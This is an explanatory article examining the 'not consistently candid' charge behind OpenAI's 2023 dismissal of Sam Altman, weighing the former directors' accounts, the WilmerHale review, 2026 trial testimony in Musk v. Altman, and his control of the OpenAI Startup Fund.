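# The candor and conduct allegations behind Sam Altman's 2023 removal as OpenAI chief executive

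## What did OpenAI's board say when it dismissed Sam Altman, and who was deciding?

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, in 2015. Its board of directors dismissed him as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, and he returned to the post five days later. The only reason the directors gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and they gave no example. Former directors, former colleagues and Altman have argued ever since over what the phrase meant and whether it was fair, at first in the press and then under oath in 2025 and 2026.

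### The statement of 17 November 2023

OpenAI (2023) published the charge in two sentences of a short announcement on its website, *OpenAI announces leadership transition*. The board wrote that after "a deliberative review process" it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". It said it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company.

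The board's statement was narrower than much of the later argument about it. The directors complained about how Altman dealt with them, not about his dealings with employees, investors or the public. "Consistently" allows that he was sometimes candid, and suggests repeated lapses rather than a single major lie. The clause about hindering the board is a separate claim about the effect of those lapses. Directors rely largely on what the chief executive tells them, so if he leaves out something important, whatever his motive, they may vote wrongly or not vote at all.

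The board also did not say whether by a lack of candor it meant that Altman had withheld information the directors needed or that he had made statements he knew were false. The two require different proof. To show withholding, an accuser has to establish that Altman knew something, that the directors needed to know it and that he did not tell them. To show a false statement, the accuser needs his actual words, evidence that they were wrong and some reason to think he knew it. Several of the allegations that came out later are clearly of one kind or the other, and a few could be either.

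The directors cited no incident, date or document in the announcement. They did not say who carried out their review, how long it took, or whether Altman had a chance to answer. They made no accusation about the safety of OpenAI's products, its finances or Altman's other businesses, and they thanked him for his "many contributions to the founding and growth of OpenAI". Most of the rest is about his successor and the company's mission.

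Other people soon offered explanations. Within three days, Fortune (2023) had reported one that ruled out security and privacy practices as the cause and blamed a "breakdown in communications between Sam Altman and the board", which was little more than a milder version of the original charge. Fortune also reported what it called a leading theory, that the directors feared Altman was commercializing the technology before proper safeguards were in place, but acknowledged that outsiders could hardly judge the decision with so little information. The directors gave fuller explanations only later, beginning with interviews in 2024.

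### The board and its powers

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with $1 billion in announced commitments from funders, and its founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years. By 2019 they had realized that the computing power they wanted would cost far more than a charity could easily raise, so the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. According to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit's board governed the whole organization.

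Under terms OpenAI set out in 2019, the nonprofit legally controlled the subsidiary as its general partner, while investors and employees were limited partners. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not vote out the directors (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described the board as "answerable only to itself". Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly learned of Altman's dismissal one minute before the public did. Under bylaws dating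 from January 2016, a majority of the directors could add or remove board members.

This arrangement makes the November 2023 charge more serious than it might be at another company. No investor sat on the board to question management, and no shareholders' meeting provided a further check. If the directors did not know what was happening at OpenAI, the nonprofit's control of the business was largely nominal. Directors who worked elsewhere had to learn about the company mainly from those who worked there, especially its chief executive.

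Six people sat on the board when the week began.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Lost both his job and his seat |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | Had no notice of the meeting; lost his seat and quit the company the same day |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Voted for removal |
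| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Voted for removal |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for removal |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Voted for removal |

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the independent directors. They did not work at OpenAI and, according to the board's statement, held no equity in it. Removing Altman took four votes, so the three of them needed the support of one of the company's own executives. Sutskever, a co-founder who had sent them a 52-page memo about Altman that autumn, supplied the fourth vote. The statement also said that a majority of the board's members were independent. This was true when the statement went out, because the independent directors then held three of four seats, but they had held only three of six before Altman and Brockman left the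 board.

Critics thought such a small board was poorly equipped to make the decision. Marissa Mayer, a former chief executive of Yahoo, wrote that most companies of OpenAI's size and consequence have 8 to 15 directors, all with more board experience. That is a fair complaint about how the directors handled the dismissal, but it has little bearing on whether Altman had been candid with them.

The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The directors wrote that she already led the company's research, product and safety work and that they had "the utmost confidence" in her. Murati was soon pushing to rehire Altman and Brockman, according to press reports that Confino cited. The board then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. In the later dispute, Musk's lawyers used her testimony against Altman.

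After the dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft offered to hire any who left, and Sutskever changed sides. Altman was chief executive again after five days, and of the directors who had sought his removal, three were gone and only D'Angelo remained, as a management scholar recounted in Digital Planet's *OpenAI is a nonprofit-corporate hybrid*.

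In October 2025, OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds a 26% stake in OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Accounts of OpenAI's current governance are therefore a poor guide to the directors' powers in 2023.

### Where the evidence comes from

The board's statement is the best evidence of what the board alleged, but it does very little to show that the allegation was true. Four directors wrote it to justify having just dismissed Altman, and they included nothing a reader could check.

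Anonymous press accounts came next. Reporters often had good access, and some of what they printed in the first week later turned out to be right. But readers cannot tell whether an unnamed source attended the meeting or heard about it secondhand, or whether two newspapers with the same story relied on the same person. Many of these sources also wanted a particular outcome, since Altman's return was under negotiation while they talked. Their accounts can suggest questions to ask, but should carry little weight unless a named source has since confirmed them.

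Interviews with former directors have the advantage of being named, firsthand accounts. But the directors were defending a decision that had failed publicly and led most of them to lose their seats, and no one with the opposing documents was there to question them. Biographies of Altman draw on more people than any interview, including people on both sides, and the biographers had time to compare accounts. But many of the people they quote are anonymous, so readers may not be able to tell when a scene rests on one participant's memory.

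Witnesses can give sworn testimony in open court or in a deposition, which lawyers take before trial and may later play to a jury. In both, lawyers for the other side can question the witness and present emails, and a witness who knowingly lies about something important risks prosecution for perjury. Sworn testimony therefore deserves more weight than the same claim from the same person in an interview.

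Sworn testimony can still be secondhand, however. A witness can truthfully swear to having heard that Altman misled someone, even if nobody has checked the claim with the person it came from. Witnesses at the 2026 trial may also have misremembered, since they were describing conversations from at least two and a half years earlier. And the lawyers, who were trying to win a case about something other than his dismissal, chose which deposition passages to play and which messages to show.

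### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018, brought that case. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. He alleged that his donations had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use the money for a charitable purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had broken that duty and enriched themselves by building a profit-driven business. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the company's conversion undone, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

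The defendants denied all of it. Their lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts, had taken part in discussions about a for-profit subsidiary, and had waited too long to sue. They also argued that he was suing to hurt a competitor of xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023.

The dismissal came up at the trial because it bore on Altman's credibility, though none of these claims required a court to decide whether he had been candid with his board in 2023. Much of the dispute concerned what the founders had said to one another years before, so the jurors had to choose whom to believe, and Musk's lawyers could point out that OpenAI's own directors had once said they could not rely on Altman. Musk also tied the dismissal to his own case. *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said he was responding to deceptive conduct that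 the board had picked up on when it fired Altman.

Both sides therefore had a lot at stake in the events of November 2023. In closing, Steven Molo, for Musk, told the jury that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win". Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, replied that every other important witness and all the documents corroborated Altman, while nothing corroborated Musk. Both lawyers were arguing for their clients. Several witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, told the court of concerns about Altman's truthfulness, which does not fit easily with Eddy's summary, at least regarding his general honesty.

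Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026. When Molo asked him whether he was trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", OPB's *Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported. In cross-examination, Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner, along with criticism from earlier in Altman's career. Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). A general denial, even a sworn one, does not settle any particular allegation, so his answers on specific incidents matter more.

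The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on any of this. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had filed after the legal deadline. The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

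The verdict in Musk's lawsuit is of little help here because the jurors ruled only on whether he had met the deadline for suing. They had to answer that question first, and would have considered whether a charitable trust existed and whether the defendants had broken it only if he had sued in time, according to CP24's *Musk, OpenAI lawyers begin closing arguments in landmark trial* (2026). They found that he had not, so the verdict form contains answers on timing alone, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) noted. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that the jurors had found the lawsuit to be an "after-the-fact contrivance", but the form does not include that finding. Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned promises to donors, and the jurors could have found for either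 side without deciding what Altman told his directors in 2023.

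## What did the former directors later say the charge meant, and how was it answered?

The jurors never reached the question of Altman's candor, so the fullest account of what the board meant comes from the directors who accused him, mainly Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They explained the charge in a magazine essay in May 2024 and in depositions that Musk's lawyers played in court in May 2026, and Toner also discussed it in a podcast interview around the time of the essay. They describe a pattern rather than one great lie, saying Altman left the board uninformed or misinformed so often that by late 2023 they no longer believed what he told them. OpenAI and Altman answer that trust broke down between the two sides, which is probably true on either side's account but doesn't establish who was at fault.

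### Six months without an explanation

On the day they dismissed Altman, the directors told him little more than they told the public. According to Lopatto and Field's (2026) courtroom reporting in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, he testified that they said he had not been consistently candid and would not explain why. He said he warned them that a blog post would throw everything into chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop it.

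Toner said the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers beforehand because they expected Altman to "do everything in his power to undermine the board" if he had any inkling of their plans. That is a reason for giving him no warning, but it does not explain why they refused him examples after firing him or why they left the staff to guess. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the firing, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

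The reasons for the later silence are less clear. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the dismissal, and the firm finished in March 2024. When Toner shared her interview online that May, she called it her "first longform interview since the OpenAI investigation closed" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She may have been waiting for the lawyers to finish, but she did not say so in that remark.

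The delay weakened the directors' evidence. If they had given Altman a list of incidents on 17 November, it would have recorded what they believed before anyone attacked them for acting on it. By the following May they had been criticized for half a year, and a skeptic could suspect that they had reshaped their memories to justify their decision. Sutskever's memo limits that suspicion, because he had written down many of his complaints before the vote.

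### The Economist essay

The first detailed explanation appeared in The Economist on 26 May 2024, in an article that mainly argued that governments should regulate AI companies. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) recalled joining the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI could police itself through its unusual structure. They had since concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and wrote that if any company could have governed itself, OpenAI would have. They used Altman's dismissal as evidence, since the board had failed despite having every formal power it needed.

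The former directors wrote that "long-standing patterns of behavior exhibited by Mr Altman" had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols", as quoted in Editor & Publisher's *Former OpenAI execs call out the company's lack of transparency*. Business Insider reported that they also stood by their decision to remove him.

This went further than the board's November 2023 statement, which had not indicated what Altman had been uncandid about. Two former directors now named key decisions and safety protocols. They also wrote that senior leaders at the company had privately told the board of "grave concerns" and believed that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying".

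In the essay, the two directors attributed that last phrase to unnamed executives. By the trial, reporters were attributing it to a director. The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026) attributed it to McCauley, and *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) described the jury watching a former board member who had voted to oust Altman over concerns about such a culture. The Mendocino Voice (2026) was more careful, reporting McCauley's testimony that the board "was hearing about" a toxic culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. The difference matters because McCauley and Toner can say firsthand that executives complained to them of lying, but only people who worked under Altman, or documents from the time, can show whether the executives were right.

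Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made a similar distinction before the trial. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) let the lawyers use deposition passages about the Economist essay because the two witnesses had written it themselves. It excluded passages in which McCauley answered questions about a Wall Street Journal article on the dismissal. No witness at the trial had written that article, so the judge treated it as hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true.

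### Toner's interview

Two days after the essay, the podcast The TED AI Show released an interview in which Toner used much stronger language. She told the host, Bilawal Sidhu, that "for years" Altman had made the board's job difficult by keeping information from the directors, giving them a false picture of what was going on at the company, and at times "outright lying to the board". Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* printed the transcript of that part. Toner had joined the board in 2021, so she could have seen about two years of Altman's conduct for herself. McCauley had served since 2018.

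Toner said she could not share every example, but she gave four. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman did not tell them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions. In October 2023, according to Toner, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a research paper he disliked.

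Toner then said that two executives had told the directors that autumn that they could not trust Altman and saw no point in giving him feedback, because they did not believe he would change. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots and other documents. Toner added that they had "since tried to kinda minimize what they told us". This is awkward for her case, because it means some of her sources no longer fully supported her in public. She thought fear of retaliation kept people from speaking against Altman. She may well be right, but it is hard to tell fear from a change of mind without hearing from the people involved.

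Toner also said in the interview that the press had overplayed the role of her paper in the dismissal. Many reports had treated the quarrel over it as the trigger, and Hetzner still wrote that things "came to a head" with it. Toner said the attempt to remove her came in late October, when the directors "were already talking pretty seriously" about firing Altman. If that timeline is right, she was not simply retaliating for his attempt to remove her, but she had also begun to think he should go before she judged his behavior in that episode.

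Toner said that "all four of us who fired him" had concluded that they could not believe what Altman told them. Sutskever later largely supported her account. He confirmed at the trial that his memo had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and said he had backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). D'Angelo's view is less clear. He voted for the dismissal but stayed on the board, which expressed full confidence in Altman in March 2024. He may have changed his mind about Altman's candor or decided that OpenAI needed Altman regardless.

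The essay and the interview should not count as two separate confirmations, because Toner contributed to both. She said she had recorded the interview a few weeks before its release, so it may well predate the essay.

### The depositions

The jury saw Toner's video deposition on 6 and 7 May 2026 and McCauley's on 7 May. Asked why the board dismissed Altman, Toner said there was "no one single cause" and that the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior". She testified that the pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to board oversight. She said the process began when Sutskever approached her with his own concerns.

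She said she was not surprised to see screenshots of ChatGPT on Twitter because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Robertson and colleagues reported that she inferred from such episodes that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". She also thought he had failed to give the directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, according to Local News Matters (2026). The Ringer quoted her as describing "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths" that he used to steer people the way he wanted.

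McCauley sorted the complaints into "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and what senior leaders were telling the board. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", she said. She said Altman's behavior led to "repeated crisis events" every few months, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. She also gave the jury an example of a statement she said was wrong, about whether a new model needed a safety review.

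The main allegation has not changed since November 2023. The original statement alleged repeated lapses in candor that hindered the board's work, and both women said so again in 2024 and under oath. Their consistency supports their account only moderately, because by the time of the depositions they had a published version to keep to. That they testified under oath adds more weight than the repetition.

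The board's statement made no complaint about safety, but safety reviews featured prominently in the testimony. Selection may partly explain the shift. Musk's lawyers offered the videos, and passages about neglected safety suited his argument that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. "Resistance to oversight" is also a wider charge than a lack of candor. A chief executive can resist oversight openly and honestly, by arguing against a new committee or refusing to change a procedure. If some of the directors' incidents were of that kind, they may have been good reasons to dismiss Altman without being examples of the lack of candor that the board publicly alleged.

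Another former director, Shivon Zilis, gave the charge some support. She served from 2020 to 2023, leaving before the dismissal, and testified that several incidents had made her doubt Altman's candor. But she has four children with Musk and has worked for his companies, so she was hardly neutral. After the dismissal she had also texted Altman that she cared about him and had no idea what was going on, though a friend could send that message and still have doubts.

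### When does a pattern prove more than its parts?

Toner based her argument on the incidents taken together. She conceded that none of them settled the matter alone, and that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous sounding explanation" for each. The directors were persuaded because he kept having to give such explanations. She said the chief executive was the board's main source of information about the company, so directors could not do their job if they could not trust what he told them.

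This argument contains two claims. The first is that so many lapses by Altman are unlikely all to have been innocent. The second is that directors cannot oversee a company through someone they do not believe. Only the first would show that Altman was dishonest. The second could hold even if the first fails, because a chief executive who forgets to report important things ten times is about as poor a source as one who hides them ten times, and a board may reasonably replace either.

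Weak evidence can add up. Suppose a given lapse is twice as likely under a chief executive who habitually withholds information from the board as under one who is merely busy. One such lapse doubles the odds of the worse explanation, and five unrelated lapses double them five times, a factor of 32. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 20 would end up at 32 to 20, somewhat better than even. The numbers are only illustrative, but Altman cannot rebut the charge just by offering a plausible excuse for each incident, because the excuses also have to be plausible together.

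The arithmetic is wrong if the incidents are not independent. Altman may have thought that product launches were management's business and that directors did not need to hear about them in advance. That one opinion would explain several unreported releases, which should then count as a single piece of evidence about his honesty. Similarly, two executives who had compared notes would provide weaker evidence than two who had reached the same view separately, and the directors themselves discussed everything "very intensively over the course of several weeks" before they voted.

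The argument from repeated incidents also fails if each incident is just as likely under either explanation, because then no number of them favors one over the other. An honest but overworked chief executive would also leave things out, so a long list of omissions may show little more than a long period of overwork.

The directors' list leaves out the times Altman kept the board informed. There must have been many over the years, and people tend to remember the occasions that went wrong. Zilis testified that Altman and Brockman disclosed their financial interest in the energy company Helion when OpenAI considered a deal with it, and did not vote. That disclosure does not make up for several omissions, but outsiders cannot tell whether the incidents Toner described were typical of Altman's dealings with the board or the worst of them.

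Directors who already doubt someone will also tend to read the next ambiguous remark as another lie. This concern applies most to the dispute over Toner's paper, because by her own account the directors were already discussing Altman's removal when it arose.

The best way to tell dishonesty from poor communication would be to look at how Altman behaved after someone complained. A busy person who learns that the board wants to hear about launches can start reporting them. Zilis testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" over the lack of communication about ChatGPT, and Toner said the directors had tried to set up better structures and processes before the autumn of 2023. If similar lapses continued after Altman had heard those complaints, misunderstanding would be a much less convincing excuse. To make that case, the directors would need to show what they asked of him, when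 they asked, and what he then failed to report, but neither the essay nor the interview sets out that sequence.

Taken together, the incidents are good evidence that these directors could not rely on Altman. They are weaker evidence that he set out to deceive them, because that claim depends more on the few incidents in which he allegedly said something untrue.

### Which examples allege a lie?

Toner's phrase "outright lying to the board" made the headlines, but it does not describe all four of her examples. In the interview she said the board "was not informed in advance" about ChatGPT and that Altman "didn't inform" it about the fund, both of which are allegations of withholding information. A commentator who asked for clarification after the broadcast reported that Altman had withheld information about the launch and the fund but had not lied about them. That report is secondhand, but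 it is consistent with Toner's words.

| Toner's example | What she alleged | What an accuser would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch | Withholding | That the directors needed to know beforehand |
| The OpenAI Startup Fund | Withholding, while he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI | That he knew the directors were unaware, and that the fund made his claim misleading |
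| Safety processes | Inaccurate statements | What he said, and that he knew it was wrong |
| The attempt to remove her | False statements to other directors | What he told them, and that he knew it was untrue |

The fund is the least clear-cut case, because someone can mislead a board with a true statement by leaving out a fact that would change how the board understood it. If Altman said he had no financial interest in OpenAI and did not mention a fund that he legally owned, the omission could matter a great deal even if he stood to gain nothing from the fund.

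On safety, Toner used the word "inaccurate", which covers honest mistakes as well as lies. She used the word "lying" for only one of her four examples, the attempt to remove her. The most serious charge against Altman, that he lied, therefore rests on fewer incidents than the broad phrase in the interview suggests.

"Miscommunication" can be a good defense against a charge of withholding information, because two people can sincerely disagree about what a board needs to hear. It is a weaker defense against an alleged false statement about a checkable fact, such as what a colleague had said. Altman could have misheard or misremembered, but he would have to explain how that happened.

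### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's main answer to the former directors has been a review by an outside law firm, WilmerHale. The review was commissioned by a special committee of two new directors: Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released a summary on 8 March 2024 (Fortune, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, 2024), and Altman rejoined the board.

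According to OpenAI's summary, the review found that the dismissal was "a consequence of a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the board. It did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The review also found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

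The summary contains no finding on whether Altman was candid. WilmerHale concluded that the November 2023 announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", which means the directors acted for the reason they gave, though they could have been sincerely mistaken. The phrase "did not mandate removal" is compatible with conduct ranging from trivial to fairly serious, because a board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive whom it is not obliged to dismiss. A "breakdown in trust" is little evidence about his honesty either way, since people lose trust both in those who deceive them and in those they misjudge.

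The criticism of how the board acted was much more definite. WilmerHale found that the directors had moved on an "abridged timeframe", without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address their concerns. The directors had announced that their decision followed "a deliberative review process". Toner's account suggests they meant several weeks of discussion among themselves, with documents from executives. They did deliberate, but without hearing from Altman, who was best placed to contest the evidence. This omission particularly weakens the argument that relies on the accumulation of incidents. Altman had apparently answered incidents one at a time as they came up, but by Toner's, WilmerHale's and his own accounts, the directors never put the whole list to him.

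OpenAI did not publish the report itself. Toner and McCauley complained in their essay that the company had not made it available to "employees, the press or the public", and it was still unpublished in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). The summary does not show which incidents the lawyers examined, what Altman told them, or whether they thought he had misled anyone.

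The committee's independence is also debatable. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported Altman's testimony that he had agreed to return on condition that the old board left and a new one took over that was "stable" and "would work with me". Taylor and Summers joined under the agreement that brought him back, and they supervised the review of his dismissal. But they have pointed out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. Zilis told the jury she was most worried because she believed the investigators had not told the public what really happened, but the live reports of her testimony do not record her showing what they had left out.

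The jurors did not hear the law firm's findings. Musk's lawyers asked the judge to exclude them, arguing that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary and that jurors might defer to a prominent firm's reputation. She allowed witnesses to mention only that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the events. She did not rule that the review was unreliable, but wrote that evidence on the scope or nature of the investigation would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". This still left the jury with a lopsided account, because it watched two former directors explain why they had lost confidence in Altman but did not learn that the firm had since found his removal unnecessary or that it had criticized how they carried it out.

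### Taylor and Summers reply

Taylor answered Toner's interview with a statement that the host read at the end of the episode. The statement did not address her examples. Taylor said he was "disappointed" that she continued to revisit these issues. He repeated WilmerHale's list of things that had not motivated the old board, and added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement.

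The employees' letter is poor evidence of whether Altman was candid. Most signers had no way of knowing what he had told his directors, and some had other reasons for signing. Rosie Campbell, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the company would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

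Taylor and Summers published a fuller reply in The Economist on 30 May 2024, as Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported. They did not accept the former directors' claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that both former directors had given "ample input" to the WilmerHale review, and that the review had found that no AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They also responded to Toner's example of the ChatGPT launch, writing that ChatGPT began as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. If the launch seemed minor beforehand, Altman's silence about it looks less like concealment.

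Taylor and Summers's argument about safety is weaker than it appears, because Toner had said that Altman misinformed the board about safety processes, not that it fired him over a dangerous product. A director can object to being misinformed without believing that any product was unsafe. Taylor and Summers still had a point. WilmerHale had interviewed the old board, yet the published findings contain no mention of misinformation about safety, which one might expect if it had weighed heavily with the directors in 2023. The full report might show whether the lawyers treated it as part of the general loss of trust or whether it mattered less to the directors then than in their later accounts.

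Taylor and Summers also said that in "six months of nearly daily contact with the company" they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" on all relevant issues. This firsthand evidence from two experienced directors counts against any suggestion that Altman cannot work honestly with a board, but it concerns a different board in a later period. Almost anyone in his position would have been forthcoming, because he had just briefly lost his job over this very complaint and, for part of those six months, lawyers were examining his record with the previous directors.

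### Altman's answer under oath

Altman answered the charge in general terms at the trial on 12 May 2026. He said the dismissal had left him completely shocked, and told the jury, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" with the board. Under cross-examination by Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, he would not concede that the directors had fired him for lying, and insisted that the cause was miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

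Much of the cross-examination dealt with Altman's character in general. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he first said he believed so, then changed his answer to yes. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been some time in his life when he had not. He denied lying to advance his business interests, and when Molo asked whether he had misled people he did business with, he said, "I do not think so". He acknowledged that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, replying, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

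These exchanges are weak evidence, though they made for good news stories. Anyone who swore that they had always told the truth would be less believable, and a lawyer can make a careful witness sound evasive by demanding a yes or no answer.

Molo then named four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who he said had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said, but did not agree. When Molo raised McCauley's testimony about a toxic culture of lying, Altman said he did "not hear" it, Futurism reported. In these answers, Altman denied the accusations without giving the jury an alternative account of what had happened. He was more specific on some subjects, including the Startup Fund, which he gave a reason for having held.

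Altman's general explanation has some support. WilmerHale also described a loss of trust, and he was right that the directors had not given him a chance to respond. But the directors also alleged a breakdown in trust. To show that misunderstanding caused it, Altman would have to go through the incidents and say what he had told the board, what he thought it already knew, and where the confusion arose.

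Molo spent more than ten minutes listing people who had called Altman dishonest, until the judge told him to move on. Altman's lawyer William Savitt afterwards called the questioning "character assassination", and Altman's lawyers complained in a court filing of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. The objection is fair when applied to a list of names, which shows only that those people share an opinion. It is weaker against Toner and McCauley, who described events on their own board and answered questions about them under oath.

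## Did Altman conceal his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund?

At the trial, Altman explained his role in the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that carried the company's name but that he legally controlled until 2024. Toner had alleged in her May 2024 interview that he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company and did not tell the board he owned the fund. Public filings show that he controlled it, but OpenAI says he had no financial interest in it, and no evidence has emerged that he made money from it. It is harder to establish what he told the directors before the summer of 2023, when they reportedly found out by accident.

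### How someone can control a fund without profiting from it

A venture fund pools money to buy stakes in young companies and is usually organized as a limited partnership. The limited partners supply most of the money, take no part in running the fund, and can lose only what they put in. The general partner chooses the investments, decides when to sell them, and is liable for the fund's debts. Because of that liability, the general partner is usually a company created for the purpose, and whoever controls that company is in charge of the fund.

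General partners normally earn money in two ways. They collect an annual management fee, often about 2% of the fund, which pays for staff and running costs. They also take a share of the profits, called carried interest, which is often 20%, once the investors have their money back. The partners can agree to set both at zero without reducing the general partner's powers.

Suppose investors put $100 million into a fund for ten years, and its investments sell for 2.5 times their cost. These numbers are invented and do not describe OpenAI's fund.

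| | Customary terms | No fee and no share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| Investors put in | $100 million | $100 million |
| Management fees over ten years | $20 million | $0 |
| Left to invest | $80 million | $100 million |
| Investments sell for | $200 million | $250 million |
| General partner's share of the profits | $20 million | $0 |
| Investors get back | $180 million | $250 million |
| Who chooses the investments | The general partner | The general partner |

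Under customary terms, the general partner collects $40 million, although much of the fee pays for salaries and rent. Under the other terms, it collects nothing and someone else has to cover the running costs, but it still decides which startups receive the $100 million.

When reporters called Altman the fund's owner, they meant he controlled it through its general partner. Most of the money belonged to the investors. But control can be valuable even to someone who isn't paid for it, because founders and investors have reason to stay on good terms with whoever hands out the money.

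### Was he the owner?

OpenAI announced the fund in 2021. It had raised $175 million by May 2023, and had invested in companies such as the video editor Descript and the legal software maker Harvey, according to Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024). The money came from outside investors, including Microsoft, which Axios described as unusual but not unique for a company-run venture fund. More unusually, neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit parent owned the fund.

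Few outsiders would have guessed that Altman owned the fund. He had called it a "corporate venture fund", a term for a fund that a company runs to invest in other businesses. Clark, in *Who Could Lead OpenAI's VC Fund?*, described it as OpenAI's startup investment fund and reported that the company's representatives were telling venture capitalists about plans for a larger second one. Hu of Reuters reported in April 2024 that OpenAI marketed the fund much like a corporate venture arm, although Altman had raised the money from outside investors and made investment decisions.

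Hu's report is also some evidence that Altman did more than lend his name to the paperwork. But he did not run the fund alone. Ian Hathaway, a partner since its launch, led the investments in Harvey and the language-learning app Speak, according to Quartz.

Altman's name appeared in the fund's federal filings. Funds that raise money privately in the United States notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form D. The Non-GAAP Investing newsletter article *OpenAI Startup Fund* cites the fund's Form D of 24 May 2023, which reported 14 investors and listed Altman as "Manager of the General Partner". The article also cites the fund's investment adviser registration as showing that he owned and controlled it.

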